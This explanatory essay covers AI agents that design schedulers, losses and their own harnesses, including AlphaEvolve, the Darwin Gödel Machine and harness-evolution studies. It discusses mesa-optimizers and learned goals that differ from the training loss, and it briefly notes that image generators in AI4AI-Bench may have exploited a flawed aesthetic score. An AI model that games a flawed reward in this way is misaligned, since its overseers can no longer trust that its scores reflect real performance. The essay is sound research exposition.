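AlphaEvolve started from the function that Google's scheduler, Borg, was already using to rank machines for each job. It scored each rewrite in a simulator based on past snapshots of jobs and machines. Google tested the best version on recent data that the search had not used, then installed it in all its data centers. On average, it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources. According to the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the new function had been in use for over a year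 by May 2025. A bad score can do only limited harm, because Borg excludes machines that can't run the job before the function ranks the rest.

According to the white paper, Google preferred this code to deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a network to make the assignments. The code performed better, and engineers can more easily understand, debug, predict and deploy it. The performance claim is hard to judge because the paper gives no scores for a trained network. The practical advantages are easy to believe for a function this short. For example, an engineer who doubts its preference for empty machines can delete two terms and rerun the simulator.

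Even this readable rule doesn't measure idle resources, which people wanted to reduce. The simulator measured them, and the search kept a function that computes something else but happens to reduce them. The difference is easy to see because the function has only four terms.

### When a written rule is enough

A written rule suits the scheduling problem because four numbers describe each choice and the simulator predicted the real gain well. A search can then test many candidate rules with little compute, and a short rule loses little information. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) discusses a less compact scheduling problem, in which jobs consist of many interdependent steps that are difficult to describe with traditional methods. Networks trained by reinforcement learning have outperformed conventional schedulers on such jobs, though the paper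 reports a significant gap between these results and practical use. Film reviews would be even harder to handle with a written rule, because a list of phrases would miss any its author had not thought of, while a network can learn thousands of weak clues from labeled examples.

Researchers can also train a network first and then derive a readable rule from it. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) trains a network to schedule jobs, records its choices in many situations, and fits a decision tree to them. A decision tree is a series of simple questions about the input, so people can follow each choice. Trees made this way can perform better and handle harder problems than trees trained directly by reinforcement learning. The successful Sokoban agents did the reverse, starting with a program and training a network to imitate it.

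*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) combines the two approaches within a single rule. The system searches for a program with some numbers left blank, then learns those numbers from results. People designed the small programming language for these programs, and the system builds on scheduling rules that industry already uses.

Agents may be able to write much longer decision rules than people would want to write themselves. One of Ganesan's problems was fitting quantum programs onto a chip where only neighboring quantum bits can interact, while adding as few extra operations as possible. Agents wrote a search program that added 12,087 operations across 26 test cases, compared with 35,685 for the better of two standard tools. It took up to an hour per case, while the standard tools usually took seconds or minutes, so part of the gain comes from extra computing. An exact checker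 confirmed every answer, and the agents didn't need to train anything.

### Why a training loss is not the network's goal

When an agent writes a new loss, it is tempting to think that it has given the network a new goal. In reinforcement learning methods like GRPO, the reward affects the network only through the size and direction of each update. With A for an answer's advantage, the basic steps are

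```
in training:  weights = weights + rate × A × gradient of log p(answer)
in use:       answer  = a sample from p(answer | question, weights)
```

The second line contains no reward. The network may have learned to compute something similar internally, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

Suppose the marked squares in every Sokoban training puzzle lie along the right-hand wall. One network might learn to push boxes onto marked squares, and another to push them to the right-hand wall. Both would get the same loss on every training puzzle, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either. They would play differently on a puzzle with marked squares elsewhere.

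Hubinger and colleagues (2019) supplied the standard terms for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the learning algorithm the base optimizer because it searches for weights that do well on the loss. They call the trained network a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible plans itself and rates them by some objective, which may differ from the loss. A network that scores well without any internal search is not an optimizer in this sense, even if its behavior maximizes an objective. An example would be a Sokoban network that has only learned a good response to each common pattern of boxes.

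Alex Turner made a related argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward directly. Turner argues that we shouldn't expect training to produce such an agent by default, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which need not involve a goal of getting reward.

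Some readers replied that the title is too sweeping. An agent that plans by comparing predicted rewards does aim at reward, and whether other trained agents do depends on their training. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a network directly from rewards, without planning through a model of the world. Another objection was to the wording, since "the agent's target" could mean what the training algorithm improves or what the trained network pursues. *Two notions of a goal* draws a similar line between success metrics, which guide the feedback that changes an agent, and target states, which the agent tries to bring about. Once a network stops learning, only the target states still affect what it does.

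Turner and his critics largely agree that a new loss changes which behavior training strengthens, and that people have to test the finished network to find out what it learned. The choice of loss still matters, because a network can exploit a flawed reward without representing it, as some image generators in AI4AI-Bench may have done with their aesthetic score.

### Agents that rewrite a harness

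Rewriting a harness doesn't change the network's weights, so it takes much less computation than training. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical machine that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on programming problems instead. It began with a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, it picked one or more agents from an archive, had each rewrite itself, and tested the results. The share of problems it solved on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, rose from 20% to 50%.

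After the rewrites, the agent had a more precise editing tool and made several attempts at each problem, and a language model chose the best attempt. The whole run took about two weeks.

Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design a harness for AIME, the mathematics competition. The harness could call a small language model at most ten times per question, and the best design used seven calls. Three calls solve the problem in different styles, three more check those solutions, and the last combines them into one answer. The researchers report that this design beat single answers and majority votes. Each candidate answered only 30 questions, three times each, so part of the best one's score is probably luck. The design also helped on questions from two other years and with three other models, which is better evidence, though the paper shows the size of these gains only in plots.

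### Did the rewrites cause the gains?

Rewriting the harness clearly helped the Darwin Gödel Machine, but much of the gain didn't depend on the agent getting better at rewriting itself. When the original agent made all the edits, the score still reached 39.0%, a gain of 19 points instead of 30. Without the archive, the score reached only 23.0%. Some of the improvement probably also comes from the extra attempts.

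The gains carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the best harness raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the search used o3-mini and roughly doubled that model's score, but the resulting harness added only 1.3 and 1.2 points with two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues also count these Polyglot results as evidence that the improvements carry over, but such small gains seem to be weak evidence.

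In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether harness evolution, which rewrites an agent's harness, works better than retrying with the original harness. Each method had five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. When the methods could use the tasks' own tests to recognize a correct solution, five independent attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of tasks. Harness evolution solved 79.0%, counting a task as solved if any of its five attempts passed.

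A better harness could still be useful later, because people can reuse it on new tasks without making five attempts at each one. But with one attempt per task, the evolved harness solved only 69.7% of tasks, compared with 67.6% for the original, so reusing it would bring little gain. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) found a similarly small difference at equal budgets on the household game ALFWorld, where the evolved harness was ahead by just two games. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports gains over the starting harness in all nine of its pairings of model and benchmark, but it doesn't compare against repeated attempts.

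Games gave better results. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to discover, Wang and colleagues found that revising the harness for each game beat revising only the attempts by 80%. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested whether such revisions help on other games in the same benchmark. Language models built 27 harnesses and revised each one twice after seeing results from five games. Scores out of 100 rose by 8.4 points on those five games and by 2.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4) on twenty others. Both studies' results would make sense if most revisions capture facts about particular games rather than better ways to play in general.

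The best evidence that rewriting can produce a generally better harness comes from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Weco AI. Over eight days, one agent proposed 99 rewrites of another research agent. Every version had the same dollar budget for model calls and experiments, so none could score higher by spending more. The system chose between versions by their scores on data that the agent under test never saw. Seven rewrites set new records and raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of Weco's hand-built agent. They changed how the agent searches and how it manages its memory. The final version also matched or beat the hand-built agent on four benchmarks that weren't used for selection.

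The hand-built agent proposed all of the rewrites, so the loop was less recursive than the title suggests. When an improved agent proposed them instead, the results were too noisy to show whether it did better.

In the Infinity Machine, self-rewriting contributed nothing to the discoveries. The system wrote four pieces of advice based on its own records, such as not repeating searches covered in earlier notes. With this advice, its score on one set of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, but its costs doubled, and the change was rejected under the system's own rules. Ganesan's manual changes seem to have mattered more. He replaced the list of strategies that the harness assigns to agents working on mathematics, and in the next session an agent wrote a certain quantum state as a sum of ten simpler states, two fewer than the best earlier result. That session also had notes from the first one, so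 the new strategies may not fully explain the improvement.

### The task usually decides the product

These examples can't show whether agents prefer networks or programs, because each task accepted only certain kinds of answer.

| Task | Required answer | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | A trained version of a given model | Rules out a program without a network |
| AI4AI-Bench | Code that produces a model | Rules out a program without a network |
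| MLE-bench | A file of predictions | Hides what produced the predictions |
| Google's scheduling | A function that scores machines | Strongly favors short code |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Rules out new weights |

What agents build depends heavily on what they are required to submit. For Sokoban, the agents already had a solver that could play the puzzles, but they trained a network to copy it because Chi and colleagues score the model that the submitted code produces. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the opposite restriction. Zhang and colleagues would like agents to rewrite their own training scripts as well, but left this out because training a language model takes too much computation.

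Ganesan's agents produced circuits, search programs, small networks and a chip design, but each problem statement specified what to build. Lehmann and Vahdati gave their agents a freer choice. They required only a script that could play a game without human help, and the agents decided how to divide the work between ordinary code and a language model. But the instructions and tools were for building a harness, and the agents couldn't play the live games while writing it, which would have made it hard to train a network on those games.

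A fairer test would give agents a simulator, a set of examples, a GPU and access to a language model, and accept any program that makes good decisions within a time limit. The researchers could vary how many numbers describe each decision, to see at what point agents switch from writing rules to training networks. In some runs, they could also require that a person be able to follow every decision, as Google's engineers can with the scheduling function.
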